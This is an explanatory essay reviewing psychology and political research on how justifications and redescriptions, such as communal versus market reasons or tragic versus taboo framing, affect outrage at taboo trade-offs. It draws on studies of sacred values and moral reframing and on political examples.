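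### What a lower score means

With the communal reason, people thought the unnamed drug's price rise less unfair, but still unfair on balance, as distress stayed above the midpoint in both experiments (4.61 and 4.97). Distress did drop below the midpoint for prayer (2.81) and the cholesterol drug (3.47), but the prayer story had started at the midpoint and the cholesterol story was compared only with a market version.

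The word "distress" also covers different questions. In the prayer study with the mental load, participants rated outrage and anger directly. In Studies 5 and 6, they rated only fairness and support. Someone can think a price is unfair without feeling much about it, so these two studies measure disapproval more than moral outrage.

Only Study 2, the prayer study, included a group that read no justification. In the other experiments, people may have reacted differently to the two justifications because the communal one calmed them, because the market one annoyed them, or both. This is a concern in the drug studies, since few companies would announce that they were raising prices to keep up "record-breaking profits". In the prayer study, the market justification was no worse than no justification, which suggests that the difference arose because the communal one calmed people. Without a similar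 comparison group, the drug studies can't show whether the same is true for drug prices.

The justifications also differed in more than wording. A company that promises to spend the money on research tells customers something different about where their money will go than a company that mentions investors, so participants who preferred the research may have been responding sensibly to that information. The prayer story comes closer to a pure change of description, because all three groups knew the same facts about the money and the priests, although the communal version added a religious reason. The experiments therefore show that people respond to justifications of this kind, but not how much of the effect comes from relabelling and how much from information.

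Most of the experiments used a single story each, as McGraw and colleagues acknowledge, so a particular phrase about God's community might work where another communal phrase would not. The prayer and cholesterol studies also relied on students. Participants reported what they would probably do about a church or a drug company, but no one checked whether they did it.

### Statistics that do not fit together

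Several of the printed statistics contain mistakes. These matter most for the interaction tests, which measure whether the gap between the two justifications changed from one condition to another. Three claims depend on these tests: that mental load strengthens the effect, that the effect applies only to some products, and that persuasion knowledge removes it. Researchers usually report a p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference, and by convention they treat results with values below .05 as reliable.

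In the mental load study, McGraw and colleagues report an interaction of F(1,192) = 4.1 with p < .001, but that F-value gives a p-value of about .04. They also report the gap under light load as p < .05, but its t-value of 1.96 with 96 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of participants minus the number of groups) gives p = .053, just above the usual cutoff. For the persuasion study, they report an interaction with 514 degrees of freedom, which is impossible with 158 participants. With about 154 degrees of freedom, the p-value would again be about .04.

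The paper reports no test for the interaction in the cholesterol study. It gives an effect size of 0.70, but the reported t-value corresponds to about 0.54, and it lists the mean for the wrinkle drug as 32.95 on a scale that ends at 7. In the first prayer study, it reports the overall test with degrees of freedom for two groups, although there were three. With the correct degrees of freedom, the p-value is about .003, not "< .001" as reported.

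None of these slips reverses a finding, but they do affect how confident we can be in the findings. The basic result is fairly secure, because the communal justification worked better than the market one in every experiment about prayer or a needed medicine, usually by 0.9 to 1.5 points. The evidence is weaker for the conditions that strengthen or remove this effect. The interactions for mental load, for drugs versus software and for persuasion knowledge have p-values of about .04, .02 and .04. If these effects were real and the studies large enough to detect them reliably, most of the p-values should have been below .01. Larger studies might well find that mental load or suspicion matters less than it appeared to in 2012.

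### Johar's objections

Johar accepted that relationships shape what people think of an exchange. She objected to the method, because all four of the 2005 studies asked people to respond to written stories.

When somebody surprises people in real life, they often ask why, but stories leave out much of this. In one of the 2005 studies, participants said they would charge and pay less for a watch at a yard sale when trading with a close family friend. Johar points out that a real buyer might wonder why a friend was selling her watch, conclude that she needed the money and offer her more. A buyer might also pay a friend more for a used car, trusting that the friend had looked after it.

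Stories also draw attention to the rule the researchers are studying. In another of the studies, participants read about a man who was offered money for a pen that had personal meaning for him, and many thought he should not sell it at any price. Yet people often sell sentimental objects on eBay. Johar suggests that participants described how they thought people should behave. She also criticizes the studies for treating every breach of the rules as equally serious, although a rule that applies to a $50 pen may not apply to a million-dollar house.

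The 2012 paper answers some of this. Its stories were based on existing practices, such as sending Mass requests to India. It also includes a measure that participants would have found hard to fake. After the first prayer study, they rated how much they liked cleaning products (soap, toothpaste, laundry detergent) and other products (batteries, juice, CD cases). Earlier research had suggested that people who feel morally tainted want to wash. Participants who had read the market justification or no justification rated the cleaning products 0.83 points higher than the others, compared with 0.35 points for those who had read the communal justification. The evidence is ingenious but thin, because the difference only just reached significance and the researchers obtained it by combining two of their three groups.

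Study 7 largely supports Johar on motives. When the situation led people to think about persuasion, the communal reason lost its advantage. Real customers often think about what a drug company wants, and McGraw and colleagues cite a 2005 poll in which most people recognised that the industry is driven by profit. But the adults in Study 5 presumably knew this too, and the communal reason still worked on them. Knowing that companies want money seems to be different from thinking about it while reading an announcement.

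Johar had also asked for measures of what people think when they hear a justification. The 2012 researchers varied how much attention participants could pay, but they did not record participants' thoughts. They also did not vary how serious the breach was while keeping everything else constant, or observe people spending their own money.

### Newer tests

No one seems to have directly replicated the 2005 or 2012 experiments. Several research teams have since tested related ideas, some with far more participants or more stories.

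In four experiments reported in *It's Only Wrong If It's Transactional*, by the sociologists Schilke and Rossman (2018), disreputable exchanges such as bribery offended participants less when the exchange was disguised, even though the same people ended up with the same things. The paper names four kinds of disguise: bundling the payment with other things, using a broker, presenting the payment as a gift, and pawning. The Society Pages' *What Gifts Can Buy* (2019) describes one of the stories, in which a couple hopes to adopt a new mother's baby. They openly pay her $10,000 for the child in one version and hide the payment in the others. Schilke and Rossman say disguise reduced offense largely because it made the parties' intentions less clear, made the exchange look less like a transaction, and made it seem like common practice.

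These results agree with the roommate study and extend it to more serious matters. However, they concern the form of the exchange. A couple who send money through a broker are doing something different from paying the mother directly, so a speaker who changes only the announcement may not get the same benefit.

For *Is the Price Right?*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2022) surveyed 7,612 people in Canada and the United States about sudden price rises. Most disapproved, often on moral grounds. Respondents were more accepting when the researchers drew their attention to the economic trade-off between controlled and unregulated prices. Price controls can cause shortages, so keeping prices low can have drawbacks too. Pointing out this trade-off is close to informative redescription, and it raised acceptance even though the subject was money and the reason was economic. The respondents were thinking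 about public policy, though, and not a company's excuse for its own conduct, which may explain why an economic reason did better here than in the prayer study.

*Reframing of moral dilemmas reveals an unexpected "positivity bias"* (Kim, Theriault and colleagues, 2022) is the closest test of the move from taboo to tragic. It uses 24 stories, which partly solves the problem of relying on one. In one of them, the captain of a fishing boat decides not to buy new nets that would kill fewer dolphins. In the taboo version, he has a side business selling dolphin fins on the black market. In the tragic version, the nets are so expensive that he would have to lay off many of his crew, who would struggle to find other work.

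Participants read one motive, judged the captain, then learned the other motive and judged him again. In the first study, 122 adults made these judgements on a scale from 1 to 7. For half of the stories, they read irrelevant information instead of the second motive. Judgements improved when a taboo choice turned out to have a tragic side and worsened when a tragic choice turned out to have a selfish one, but the improvement was larger. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had found that bad information usually counts for more than good. The result held in two further studies, for which the researchers had registered their plans before collecting data.

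Learning about the crew's jobs improved people's opinion of the captain more than learning about the dolphin fins lowered it. Since people had the same facts by the end in either order, their final judgments were, on average, closer to the tragic first impression than to the taboo one. Kim and colleagues attribute part of this to the causes that people see behind an act. The threat to the crew made the captain's decision look like a response to his circumstances, and the more people saw it that way, the more they revised their opinion of him.

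The advantage for good news disappeared when the researchers gave unrelated information about the same person instead of a new fact about the act. This fits an older experiment by Mann and Ferguson, described by Kim and colleagues. People read about a man who broke into his neighbours' houses and took precious things. Some later learned that the houses had been on fire and that the precious things were children, and their gut feeling about him turned positive. Others learned that he had once saved a baby from a railway track, which only weakened their bad impression.

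For Maya's director, the newborn unit should therefore count for more than the hospital's good works elsewhere, because it bears directly on why she refused the treatment. But the stories of the captain and the fire both test the effect of adding a new fact, so they don't show what happens when a speaker adds none and only calls the choice tragic.

A last set of experiments concerns redescribing an issue in routine terms. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, by Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, reports three studies in which 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 American adults received persuasive messages that used either moral or nonmoral arguments. Both kinds persuaded people, but the moral messages also made people's attitudes more moral in character, which can make them less willing to compromise, and the nonmoral messages did the opposite. The market justification for outsourced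 prayer had no such effect, perhaps because it mentioned revenue alongside something participants expected a church to keep apart from money. The messages in the three studies argued for a position, as political campaigns do, whereas the church and the drug company were defending their own decisions. Even so, the finding raises the possibility that taking the moral language out of an issue may also change how strongly people hold the value itself. The earlier experiments could not detect this because they measured reactions to one decision on one occasion.

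## Why do some people still refuse, however the trade is described?

Some people refuse a taboo trade-off because they expect it to do harm, and a speaker may be able to ease that worry. Others object to the act itself, so reassurance about its results will not satisfy them. Both groups may give the same answer in a survey, so researchers have tried to separate them by removing the expected harm, increasing the benefit or shrinking the loss, and then checking who changes their mind.

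### Markets in organs and adoption rights

Lerner, Newman and Tetlock studied reactions to markets in organs and adoption rights, and found that assuring people that everyone was reasonably well-off slightly lowered their outrage. They also ran a tougher test to find out whether opposition to these markets was pure feeling or rested on beliefs about their consequences. Tetlock's (2000) book chapter *Coping With Trade-Offs* reviews this research, and the economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in *Tetlock and Taboo* on Bet On It.

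About 90% of respondents opposed the markets. Their main complaints were that the rich would get the organs and babies, that the poor would sell out of desperation, and that there might be other solutions. The researchers then asked whether respondents would still object if the poor had vouchers, everyone had a high guaranteed income, and every method that avoided a market had failed. About 60% still objected.

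Caplan's wording leaves it unclear whether the 60% who still refused were a share of all respondents or of the original opponents. Between a third and two-fifths of the opponents changed their minds, depending on the reading. Most kept refusing even though the researchers had answered their main complaints.

Some of those who kept refusing may have objected to something other than the act itself. They may not have believed in a world with a generous income for everyone, or they may have worried about something the researchers did not address, such as relatives pressing somebody to sell a kidney. Caplan, who supports both markets, concludes that "there's just no pleasing most people." But he adds that he would never accept murdering innocent people for their organs, even to save many lives, and that no sophisticated argument about trade-offs would change his mind. He and the 60% therefore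 both rule out some acts, but they disagree about which ones.

### When a better offer causes more anger

The clearest evidence that some people object to the act itself comes from a study of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

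All the participants opposed compromise on the issues the researchers asked about. The researchers classed them as moral absolutists if they would refuse to compromise even for peace, however much their people would gain. Of the settlers, 46% were absolutists about the land of Israel, and 54% of the students were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the right of Palestinian refugees to return to their former homes. Roughly 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

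In each experiment, a random third of the participants judged a taboo deal, which asked their side to give up something important for peace. Another third judged the same deal with a material benefit added. The rest judged the original deal plus a symbolic concession instead, in which the other side also gave up something sacred. The table shows one experiment from each survey.

| Participants | Taboo deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
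|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
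| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

A second experiment in each survey asked participants to recognise the other people's historic claim. For settlers and refugees, the added benefit in these versions was a life of peace and prosperity instead of money.

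Participants who were not absolutists were less angry about the improved deal and less supportive of violent opposition to it, while absolutists in all three groups were angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction, but the results for settlers and students were strong enough to pass a stricter test.

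The symbolic concession, by contrast, reduced anger and disgust among absolutists in all three groups. It roughly halved students' odds of intense anger compared with the plain taboo deal, cut settlers' odds of intense support for violence to about a quarter, and roughly halved refugees' odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack. Average support for violence also fell among refugees, but the fall among settlers narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06). For students, the paper reports improvement only in anger and similar emotions.

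The deals were hypothetical, and supporting violence in a survey is not the same as committing it. But the issues could decide where participants lived, which makes this a more serious test than asking students about a fictional hospital.

### Why money can be an insult

Ginges and colleagues propose that people follow a rule against judging a sacred commitment by its costs and benefits. A bigger payment makes this calculation more obvious, so it provokes more outrage.

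*Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) describes interviews that support this explanation. In 2005, researchers asked families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers how much compensation a bomber's family should receive. Respondents found 10,000 dinars more acceptable than 100,000, and 100,000 more acceptable than a million. They could see a small sum as help for a family that had lost a wage earner and perhaps its house, whereas a large sum would have suggested that the bomber had died for money.

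The offer of peace made absolutists angrier, which is harder to explain. Peace saves lives, and most people hold life sacred, so the offer should have made the deal look more like a tragic trade-off. They may have seen it as another inducement, or even as a threat, since the other side was offering to stop the violence only if absolutists gave up their claim.

The reaction may also have a less psychological explanation. A generous deal is more likely to win over people who are not absolutists, so anyone determined to stop it has more reason for alarm. We cannot tell from the experiments how much of the reaction was insult and how much was alarm.

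Atran writes in a 2018 essay for the Library of Social Science that work with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians also found that material offers can backfire. A later review, *What Sustains Wars*, applies this idea to programmes that try to buy off would-be extremists, but says only that they "could well backfire."

Maya's parents might react the same way. If they think of the appeal as something they owe their daughter, raising the health service's payment from $50,000 to $500,000 would probably offend them more.

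### Why a symbolic concession helps

The symbolic concessions changed little in practice. The settlers' original deal already said Israel would take in no refugees, so if the Palestinians had given up their claim to return, the number of people moving there would have stayed the same. The concessions also did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would work. Ginges and colleagues think people want both sides to bear equal losses, so they resent a sacrifice less when the other side makes one of the same kind.

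The symbolic deals differ slightly from the tragic trade-off that Robert faced when he had to choose between two children. Robert loses one of two things that he holds sacred himself, while in the deals each side gives up something of its own. Fiske and Tetlock would probably call such an exchange equality matching. But the concession does provide evidence that the choice involves more than one sacred value, which a tragic description needs. If a politician merely calls a withdrawal "painful for everyone", listeners have to take this on trust, but they have a reason to believe it when the other side has visibly given up something sacred.

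The experiments did not test wording alone. Atran and Axelrod quote a member of the US National Security Council who said that Ariel Sharon, then Israel's prime minister, had berated the settlers being removed from Gaza for wasting money and endangering soldiers. According to the official, Sharon realised too late that he should have called them Zionist heroes making yet another sacrifice. That might have worked, but one politician's regret is not enough evidence to tell.

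Concessions also have to seem sincere. Atran and Axelrod contrast two public statements:

- In 1951, Israel badly needed money but refused to discuss compensation from West Germany until the Germans publicly declared their contrition. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer then acknowledged the "immeasurable suffering" of the Jews, though he also claimed that most Germans had abhorred the crimes and taken no part in them. Atran and Axelrod call this half-hearted, but it was enough to start a reconciliation.
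- In 2004, US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld apologised for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq and blamed a few wayward soldiers. Many people in the Arab and Muslim world angrily dismissed the apology as insincere.

Even a sincere concession may only open the discussion. When Atran and Axelrod's team asked Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, whether he would accept a hypothetical peace without a right of return, he said no. When they added substantial American aid, he replied, "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He said that an apology would be important, "but only as a beginning", because his people had lost houses and land. The prospect of an apology made it possible to discuss a material settlement, which money alone had not.

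### Absolute claims that give way

Many people who say they would never make a trade have thought about it less than a settler or a refugee has. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) tested how firmly people hold to such claims. Their term "protected value" means a value that people say they would not trade for any benefit, similar to a sacred value. They suspected that many of these claims were overgeneralisations, like agreeing that all apples are red without thinking of a green one.

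In their first experiment, 50 students considered 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or exposing steelworkers to hazardous chemicals. They called 57% of these unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. When an interviewer asked them to imagine benefits that would justify the actions, they could do so for about half of the ones they had ruled out, but they withdrew only about 10% of their absolute answers.

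The effect was stronger in Experiment 4, which had 63 participants and a control group. Among participants who looked for counterexamples to every item, the share of absolute answers fell from 55% to 37%. Others looked for counterexamples to only half of the items, and their answers to the remaining items did not change. Participants softened an absolute claim only after finding an exception to that particular claim.

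Most of the counterexamples in this experiment involved giving up something to save more of the same thing, such as one species for several others. These are close to tragic trade-offs and suggest that people find it easiest to imagine an exception when something sacred is at stake on both sides. The researchers warn, though, that earlier questions about sacrificing some lives or species to save more may have made participants think of this kind of exchange.

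Experiment 5 examined conflicts between sacred values by asking participants to imagine that they were the US president and had to cut one of two programmes they had said they would protect. In 66% of these cases, they did not think it immoral to sacrifice either one. But in 23%, they said that such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12% when they had not treated the programmes as sacred. Listeners who are told that a choice is tragic may therefore accept that one sacred value can be sacrificed for another, but doubt that the two really conflict.

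The researchers also reduced the size of the loss. In Experiment 6, 49 people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might harm people or wild species. The table shows how often they approved it when the benefit was certain.

| Chance of harm | Participant had not ruled out the harm | Participant had ruled out the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |

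Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held." People who had refused to accept any harm were more willing to approve the wheat when the chance of harm was tiny. If they had given the loss infinite weight, even a small chance of it would have outweighed any benefit. But Baron and Leshner acknowledge that people may treat a very small chance as zero, in which case they have not knowingly accepted a trade.

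This conclusion seems to contradict the results from the West Bank and Gaza. Both teams identified absolutists by asking, in much the same way, whether any benefit could be great enough. That question probably picks out people who have not yet thought of an exception as well as people who have considered the matter for years and still refuse. Baron and Leshner asked for counterexamples, but not from people whose homes depended on the answer. Ginges and colleagues did not ask for them, so the studies cannot show how many settlers or refugees would have softened if asked.

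### Why taboo choices are easy to refuse

In *What's bad is easy*, Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007) explain why some refusals might resist this kind of questioning. In their first experiment, 248 people each judged 11 of 22 proposals. Participants disapproved most of a car company that declined to recall cars with a known defect because repairs would cost too much for the few lives saved, and least of a company that planned to grow artificial skin for burn patients.

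People found the best and worst proposals easier to think about than those in between. Disapproval was strongest among those who felt angry or disgusted and also thought the proposals were simple. This may be because thinking hard makes a proposal seem less awful, or because people see no need to think hard about something that seems obviously wrong.

The researchers tried to distinguish these explanations by changing how people thought. In a second experiment, with 719 students, they asked some participants to remember a seven-digit number and gave some a scrambled version of the text. Neither change affected how strongly participants disapproved, although those remembering a number asked for less money to accept the proposals. In a third experiment, the researchers told half of 274 participants to think hard and the other half to let their feelings flow. The instructions made almost no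 difference, and many of those told to think hard still listed emotional reactions, some of them vulgar.

Lichtenstein and colleagues favour the view that people do not need to think about a proposal's details when it breaks a basic norm. This agrees with Hanselmann and Tanner's finding that taboo choices were easier than tragic ones.

They also interpret Baron and Leshner's results differently. They argue that a general statement such as "I would never trade a life for money" expresses an attitude and does not predict what someone will do in a particular case. Some people will find a given case merely difficult and others will find it repugnant, and they expect only the second group to keep refusing when challenged. They point out that in the wheat experiment, 61.8% of the strictest refusals held even when the harm was least likely and the benefit was certain.

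That figure is weak evidence, because Baron and Leshner's test for this strictest group used only 12 participants. Lichtenstein and colleagues predicted that people would hold firm in the most repugnant cases, but they did not test this by challenging anyone's refusal. Kim and colleagues' story of the fishing captain suggests that even easy judgements can change, since people judged him less harshly once they learned that his crew's jobs were at stake.

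### Does more time to think help?

If refusal were only a gut reaction, it should weaken when people slow down. Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,501 people. Half had to answer quickly, within 35 seconds for each longer scenario, and the other half had to wait at least that long before answering.

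Participants judged four cases, including whether to allow a market in kidneys. For that case, they read that a market would end the shortage and save patients from dying on the waiting list, but that most sellers would be poor. About 32% of those under time pressure accepted the market, compared with 29% of those who had to wait. Across all four cases, participants in both groups chose the repugnant but more efficient option about a third of the time. The small difference was not statistically reliable, and it went against the prediction, since people with longer to think were slightly less accepting.

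The time limits did affect other decisions. When the same people divided money between themselves and a stranger, those under time pressure were less likely to choose the option that produced the most money overall. This makes it less likely that the time limits failed to affect repugnance only because they were too weak.

Persson and Tinghög note that their result fits the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that people mostly use deliberation to justify their gut feelings. However, participants who had to wait spent an average of only 49 seconds on the longer questions, and nobody gave them a new fact or asked them to look for an exception. Baron and Leshner's participants sometimes changed their minds when they found a specific exception. Having more time probably matters less than using it to consider new facts or look for exceptions.

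Changing how the outcomes are worded may not help either. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as lives saved or as lives lost. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values*, adapted this problem and found no such framing effect among people with protected values. They had suspected that these people pay more attention to the act and less to its outcome, which would give them little reason to care how the outcome is worded.

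### How to tell the two kinds of refusal apart

People's stated reasons don't reliably explain why they refuse, because most opponents of organ and adoption markets kept refusing after the researchers had addressed their main objections. Changing the trade and observing how people respond reveals more.

Suppose two people object to the health service's payment to Maya's parents. Anna worries that the parents were desperate and accepted too little. Ben thinks nobody should pay parents to stop pleading for their child. If the service raised the payment to $500,000, Anna would probably object less and Ben would object more, as the absolutists did when researchers improved the peace deals. If the service showed that the parents were well-off and had taken independent legal advice, Anna might be satisfied, but Ben would not.

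Ben's refusal might still be less firm than it sounds. He may never have considered a case in which such a payment would be right, so the director could ask him to think of one. He may also distrust the service, and people who suspect a speaker's motives can reject a reassurance they would otherwise accept. To rule this out, the director would have to ask Ben whether he believed her as well as whether he approved.

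If Ben believes her, can't think of an exception and still objects, a new description of the payment probably won't persuade him. But he might accept the same $50,000 if the service gave it to the parents and let them continue their appeal, because the service would no longer be doing what he objects to.

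## What happens when politicians and advocates redescribe a trade-off in public?

Politicians address allies, opponents and undecided voters at the same time, and rivals answer within hours. A description that reassures one group can alienate another, so redescribing a trade-off may hurt a speaker as much as it helps.

### The cost of admitting a trade-off

In research that Caplan describes on Bet On It, Tetlock tested this with abortion, an issue on which both sides believe they are defending something sacred. He classified students as pro-choice, pro-life or ambivalent and had them judge politicians who argued for one side or the other. Some politicians denied that any trade-off existed. Others admitted that one existed and that the right answer was uncertain. Another group called the trade-off highly complex, accepted that people on both sides had legitimate feelings, and gave philosophical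 reasons for leaning one way.

The more complex the politician's reasoning was, the less his own side trusted and respected him. Tetlock calls this the "traitor" effect. The other side gave him little credit for recognising its point of view, and may even have liked him slightly less. Only students who were deeply ambivalent about abortion preferred politicians who reasoned in a complex way.

In the hospital experiment, by contrast, readers thought better of Robert for agonising over the choice between two sick children. They had no reason to favour either child, but a committed partisan on abortion probably sees one value as sacred and the other as an excuse. To that partisan, a politician who dwells on the other side's claim may seem to be hesitating over an obvious choice. Calling a choice tragic therefore works best with people who already care about both values.

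Listeners' expectations of politicians also matter. In a related experiment, Tetlock and his colleagues prompted some participants to think of politicians who acknowledge trade-offs as thoughtful statesmen, and others to think badly of them. Only the participants given the statesman prompt favoured speeches that admitted a trade-off. Those given a neutral prompt were about as negative as those prompted to disapprove, which suggests that distrust was the normal reaction. This helps explain why officials turn to smokescreens and buck-passing instead.

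### Arguing from the audience's own values

Advocates can avoid the traitor effect by keeping their position and changing the value they appeal to. *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) describes moral reframing as presenting a position to its usual opponents in terms of values they already hold. For example, a speaker might defend same-sex marriage to conservatives by appealing to national cohesion. Like the director's announcement about community, this gives listeners another sacred value to serve.

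Most of this research relies on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five groups: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity). American liberals tend to stress care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight to loyalty, authority and purity than liberals do.

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer ran the best-known experiments. In 2013 they found that conservatives were about as favourable to environmental protection as liberals when a message described pollution as contamination that people needed to clean up. In 2015 they tested other issues by having participants read a short article that supported a policy with either its usual moral argument or a reframed one, then rate the policy from 1 to 5. The table shows how much more the intended readers supported each policy after reading the reframed article instead of the usual one.

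| Policy | Usual argument | Reframed argument | Intended audience | Extra support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act ("Obamacare") | Health coverage is a basic right | Leaving people uninsured means more infected and diseased Americans | Conservatives | 0.38 |
| High military spending | The military unites the nation and keeps it great | The military helps disadvantaged people escape poverty and inequality | Liberals | 0.52 |
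| Same-sex marriage | All citizens deserve equal treatment | Same-sex couples are proud, patriotic Americans | Conservatives | 0.58 |

In the marriage experiment, support for same-sex marriage was 0.52 points higher among conservatives who read the patriotic article than among those who read about the history of skiing. The reframed argument therefore won support, and its advantage over the usual arguments can't be explained only by the usual ones annoying conservatives. In the military experiment, liberals changed their minds largely because the article convinced them that the armed forces promote fairness. That is partly a factual claim, so the article did more than relabel the spending.

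The "conservatives" in these results were only slightly right of center. The figures are estimates for someone one standard deviation more conservative than the average participant, and the samples leaned liberal. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) through 4 (moderate) to 7 (very conservative), such a person scored about 4.7 in the health care experiment and 4.9 in the marriage experiment. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about firm opponents.

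### Larger and stricter tests

A much larger experiment led by Jan Voelkel, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, found smaller effects. It tested ten well-known climate messages on 13,544 Americans, under a plan that reviewers had accepted in advance. The purity message raised concern about climate change the most, by 2.47 percentage points. The gain in the skiing comparison was 0.52 points, or about 13% of the scale's length. The two figures come from different topics and audiences, but such a large gap suggests that the early experiments overstated what a single message can do.

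The results by party fit the theory less well. If a purity message works because it matches conservative values, it should move Republicans more than Democrats. Voelkel's team ran 90 tests for such party differences across all the messages, and only 12 were statistically significant, when four or five would be expected by chance. No message increased donations to environmental groups, and one about scientific agreement reduced them. Even the message that changed beliefs most moved them by only a few points, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*.

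*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), another large experiment, tested ways to encourage public, political and financial advocacy on climate change. It included a purity message, which Feinberg and Willer helped write, about protecting America's natural wonders from pollution. In The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), Goldwert and her colleague Vlasceanu say the main obstacle now is applying findings from controlled experiments in real life. The article also notes that campaigns usually combine several approaches, such as moral framing and signs of bipartisan support, so results for one message at a time may not carry over.

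Appeals to patriotism have done worse than Voelkel's purity message. Wolsko and colleagues (2016), in *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, reported that moral framing changed attitudes to climate change. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, repeated the work in two preregistered studies, and appeals to conservative values did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives in either.

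*Republican Pushback on Patriotism-Linked COVID-19 Vaccine Message* (2025) tested a message telling Republicans that vaccination was patriotic, attributed to a public health official, a Republican voter or a Democratic voter. Among those who had not already had a booster, the message either had no effect or, more often, made them less favourable to vaccination. The backlash was stronger when the speaker was a Democrat or an official. People may resent a patriotic appeal from someone they suspect of using their values to persuade them, much as people who are thinking about persuasion discount a company's talk of community.

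Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) argue in *Red, blue, and morally alike* that results are also mixed because campaigners guess wrongly about what their audience values. Across three experiments with 3,455 people, care and compassion was the top value for most liberals and most conservatives. Climate messages that matched a person's own top value modestly increased concern and support for climate policies across the political spectrum. Messages built on a wrong guess backfired among moderates and conservatives. Similarly, in a field experiment by Kalla and co-workers, described by Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, support for abortion rights rose after canvassers adapted the conversation to the values each person expressed.

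People rarely use the technique unprompted. When Feinberg and Willer asked participants to write an argument that would win over their opponents, fewer than 10% appealed to the opponents' values. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla then gave 249 American liberals a choice between two ready-made environmental messages for a conservative audience, and 73% picked the one written in conservative terms. Those who picked it thought it would work, while those who refused it wanted to stay true to their own beliefs. Participants as a whole still felt better about the integrity of the liberal message. For some advocates, using the other side's moral language is itself close to a taboo trade-off, because it gives up sincerity for votes.

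### Four redescriptions outside the laboratory

Life insurance is the classic historical case. In the early nineteenth century, many Americans saw it as a wager on death, and religious critics objected that it put a price on something that belonged to God. In *Morals and Markets* (1979), the sociologist Viviana Zelizer describes how insurers and sympathetic ministers presented it as a father's duty to protect his wife and children after he died. Sales grew quickly from the 1840s. Zelizer argues that economic conditions alone cannot explain the change, since Americans had long been willing to insure ships and buildings. Both descriptions remain available, as Bierson points out in *The Politics of Imponderables* (2020) when he asks whether a policy is a bet on a loved one's death or security for one's children.

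The argument over COVID-19 lockdowns developed within weeks. In March 2020 Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor of Texas, said on Fox News that he and many other grandparents would risk their lives to preserve the country for their grandchildren. He was already describing a trade of one sacred value for another, but many listeners, including Bierson, heard an offer to trade old people for economic growth. Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, replied that the state would not put a dollar figure on human life. President Donald Trump warned that a deep recession would itself kill people, including by suicide.

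Supporters of reopening could also point to lives outside the United States. Bierson cites a United Nations University paper estimating that the economic disruption could push half a billion people back into poverty. He writes that this changes how he sees the choice, and that he starts to feel outraged at rich countries for protecting themselves at the expense of poor ones. He is only one person, however, and a philosopher examining his own reactions. The wider public did not change its mind so fast. In April and May 2020, Pew Research Center found that about two-thirds of Americans worried more that states would lift restrictions too soon than too late. Even so, most states had begun to lift them by the end of May.

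In 2025 Republicans in the US Congress passed a tax and spending law that cut Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would leave about 10 million more people uninsured by 2034. Democrats said it took health care from the poor to pay for tax cuts for the rich. The White House said it protected Medicaid for those who really needed it by removing waste, fraud and abuse. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CBS that requiring people to work in return for coverage had a "moral component", because work gave them dignity. The Senate passed the bill only with the vice-president's casting vote.

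Britain's Labour government tried something similar in the same year. It planned to tighten the rules for personal independence payment, a benefit that helps disabled people with extra costs, as part of a package meant to save about £5 billion a year. Opponents accused ministers of balancing the books on the backs of disabled people. Prime Minister Keir Starmer and his ministers said there was a moral case for reform because the system trapped people who could work. The benefit does not depend on whether a person has a job, so this reason fitted the cut poorly. The government itself estimated that its welfare changes would push 250,000 more people into relative poverty. More than 120 Labour MPs backed an attempt to block the bill, and ministers dropped the tighter rules hours before the vote in July.

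Johnson and Starmer both presented a saving as a way of giving people the dignity of work, but only Johnson succeeded, so the wording alone can't explain the outcome. Republicans had promised tax cuts that needed paying for, and their president put heavy pressure on anyone who wavered. Many Labour MPs had entered politics to defend the benefits their government was trying to cut.

### Did the new description cause the change?

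In hindsight, a new description can easily look like the cause of acceptance, because opinions, events and interests all change together. In the 1840s, for example, more Americans depended on a wage that stopped when the earner died, so the need for life insurance was growing just as its sellers were improving its image. Zelizer also describes how companies advertised policies more openly as business once the product was respectable, so in that case the change in language followed acceptance.

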